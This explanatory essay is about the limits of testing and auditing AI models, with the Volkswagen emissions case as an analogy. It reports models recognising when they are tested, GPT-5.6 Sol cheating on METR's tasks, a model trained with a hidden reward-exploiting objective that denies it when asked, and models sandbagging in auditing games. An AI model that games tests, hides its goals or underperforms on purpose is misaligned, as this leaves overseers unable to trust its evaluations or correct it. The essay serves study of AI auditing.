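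A road test can show that a car pollutes too much, whatever the cause, without anyone reading its software. It can also keep such cars from being approved, and the European Union added one to its approval process in 2017. Examiners learned other things from the software, such as whether the behaviour was deliberate and which models had it, but they still had to measure how much a car emitted.

### From test questions to real use

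Volkswagen's laboratory results were accurate, but they did not predict what the cars would do on the road. Someone evaluating an AI system makes the same kind of inference, from a set of test questions to whatever people ask later, and she needs some reason to think the system will behave the same way on both.

Suppose two language models give the same harmless answers to every question in a safety test. One would answer harmlessly whatever people asked. The other has a component that detects the test questions and handles them differently from all others. The test cannot distinguish the two models. A test that finds a dangerous skill has a similar limit, since a machine that looked up its answers in a table might have no skill beyond the questions listed there. Hardly anyone thinks present models work in either of these ways, but people believe this because they know how developers build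 and train the models, and test results alone would not justify the belief.

Random sampling from real use can still give a failure rate without much knowledge of how the system works inside, as long as the system can't detect which cases are tests. An unannounced check of customers' cars on ordinary roads comes close to this.

Language models can often tell when they are being tested. Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83, against 0.92 for people. The study measured only whether models recognise tests, not whether they behave differently in them.

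Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed internal patterns that seemed to represent the idea that the model was being tested. In some tests the model then misbehaved more often. This suggests that recognising a test can improve how a model behaves, although suppressing such patterns may also disturb other parts of its reasoning.

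### One set of runs, three estimates

People may accept the record of a test but disagree about what it measured. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR uses over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

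In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a flaw in the test or breaks the task's rules. METR's estimate depends almost entirely on how it scores the cheating runs.

| How METR scores a run with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
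|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual practice) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | none given |

Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, solving it honestly three times, failing honestly twice and cheating five times. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 80 per cent if it counts as success and 60 per cent if the evaluator leaves those runs out. The 30 per cent figure may be too low, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had found no shortcut. The 80 per cent figure credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving the runs out gives a fair estimate only if the model cheats about as often on tasks it could solve as on tasks it couldn't, and in METR's case it left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

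METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based on the general trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. Tasks without shortcuts would give a better estimate of what the model can do, but they can't show how often it cheats when it has the opportunity, and someone who wants to let it work unsupervised needs to know both.

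Besides the model's answers, OpenAI gave METR the model's written reasoning and accounts of incidents inside the company. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported the misbehaviour. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, it might be better behaved, or it might have learned to escape notice. METR writes that a traditional evaluation before release cannot distinguish these cases, because that "requires deep access to internal systems". METR did the evaluation under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

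### Watching behaviour or asking for access

Rahwan, Cebrian, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) begin *Machine behaviour* with Simon's proposal for a science of artificial things. They argue that scientists should study AI systems partly as biologists study animals, by observing what they do in their surroundings. Companies often keep their code and data secret, and even someone who has the code may not be able to predict what a system will do once it interacts with people and other machines. The programme also allows for looking inside, since one of the four questions it adapts from the biologist Niko Tinbergen's work on animals concerns the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

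The network scientist Holme, in *Minds, Machines and Herbert Simon*, thinks that this gets Simon slightly wrong. He takes the book's main lesson to be that people should study artifacts as things somebody designed, and he worries that comparisons with biology may add little. Holme and Tsvetkova (2025), in *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences*, add that Simon wanted researchers to study how people design and use artifacts, as well as what the artifacts do. Simon's writing supports both sides, since he also thought that engineers had to build time-sharing computers and watch them. For a language model, though, the design that Holme wants studied is mostly a training process, because no engineer chose the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine the model's answers.

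Casper, Ezell, Siegmann and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than a model's inputs and outputs. With "white-box" access, an auditor can examine the model's weights and internal activity, and can train it further to see what it is capable of. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. They argue that auditors who have neither can miss rare failures, can't study the model's components separately, and struggle to explain the failures they do find.

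These are good reasons to want access, but they don't show how much difference it makes in practice. Measuring that requires varying how much access auditors get to a model whose secret is already known.

### An experiment with a planted objective

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second program that scores its answers. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues taught a language model to aim for whatever a reward model wrongly rewards. They trained it on documents they had written about invented flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The model then put chocolate into recipes where it did not belong. It also exploited some of the flaws it had encountered only in the documents, and usually denied having any such aim when asked.

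Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong, without knowing what the researchers had done. Three teams could examine the model's weights and search the training data, and all three found the hidden objective, the fastest in about an hour and a half. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not find it.

The fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights, so its result doesn't show that auditors need to read a model's internals. That data contained the invented documents, and searching it helped the other teams a great deal. Only one team was in the restricted group, so its members' skill or luck may also have mattered. In a later analysis, the researchers found evidence of the objective in the model's internal activity without using the training data. They already knew what to look for, so this is weaker evidence than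 a blind search would have given.

Larger experiments since then have given less support to internal methods. Sheshadri, Ewart, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and had an automated investigator examine them with different sets of tools. Tools for reading the internals sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that worked from the outside, especially those that had another model generate a wide range of questions. Some tools produced useful evidence on their own but helped the investigator little, because it did not always use that evidence well. The way the researchers trained each model also greatly affected how easily the investigator found the hidden behaviour.

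Taylor, Black, Bowen and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute gave auditors a harder problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). Some of their models had learned to do worse than they could on certain tests, and the auditors had to identify those models. They could not do so reliably with either outside tests or tools for reading the models' internals. A little further training on correct answers brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved models that had not learned to do this, so improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding ability. This method requires auditors to be able to change a model's weights, but not to understand them.

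### Limits of reading a model's internals

The researchers who searched Volkswagen's software were reading a program written by engineers, and they had documents for many of its parts. An auditor of a language model has to find the meaningful parts herself. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks the model's internal activity into many recurring patterns. Researchers label a pattern by looking at the texts that activate it, so the label is a hypothesis about what the pattern does. The patterns also reproduce the activity only approximately, and what they leave out may matter.

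Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used related methods to trace how a Claude model reached particular answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* they show, for example, that it chose rhyming words before writing the lines that end with them. They tested such explanations by altering patterns inside the model and checking whether the answer changed as expected. But they report that the method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each explanation also covers a single answer, and an auditor usually wants to know what a model will do across millions of them.

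Simpler tools sometimes work better. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders did worse than a basic statistical classifier at using a model's internal activity to detect harmful requests. Such a classifier can flag a request without explaining why, and it may fail on requests unlike its training examples, so people have to test it on new cases, just as they test the model.

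In the auditing experiments, the researchers had planted the behaviour and could check every answer, but with an ordinary model nobody has an answer to check against. If an auditor finds a suspicious pattern, she can alter it and see what happens. If she finds nothing, she can't tell whether the model has no hidden objective or her tools missed one.
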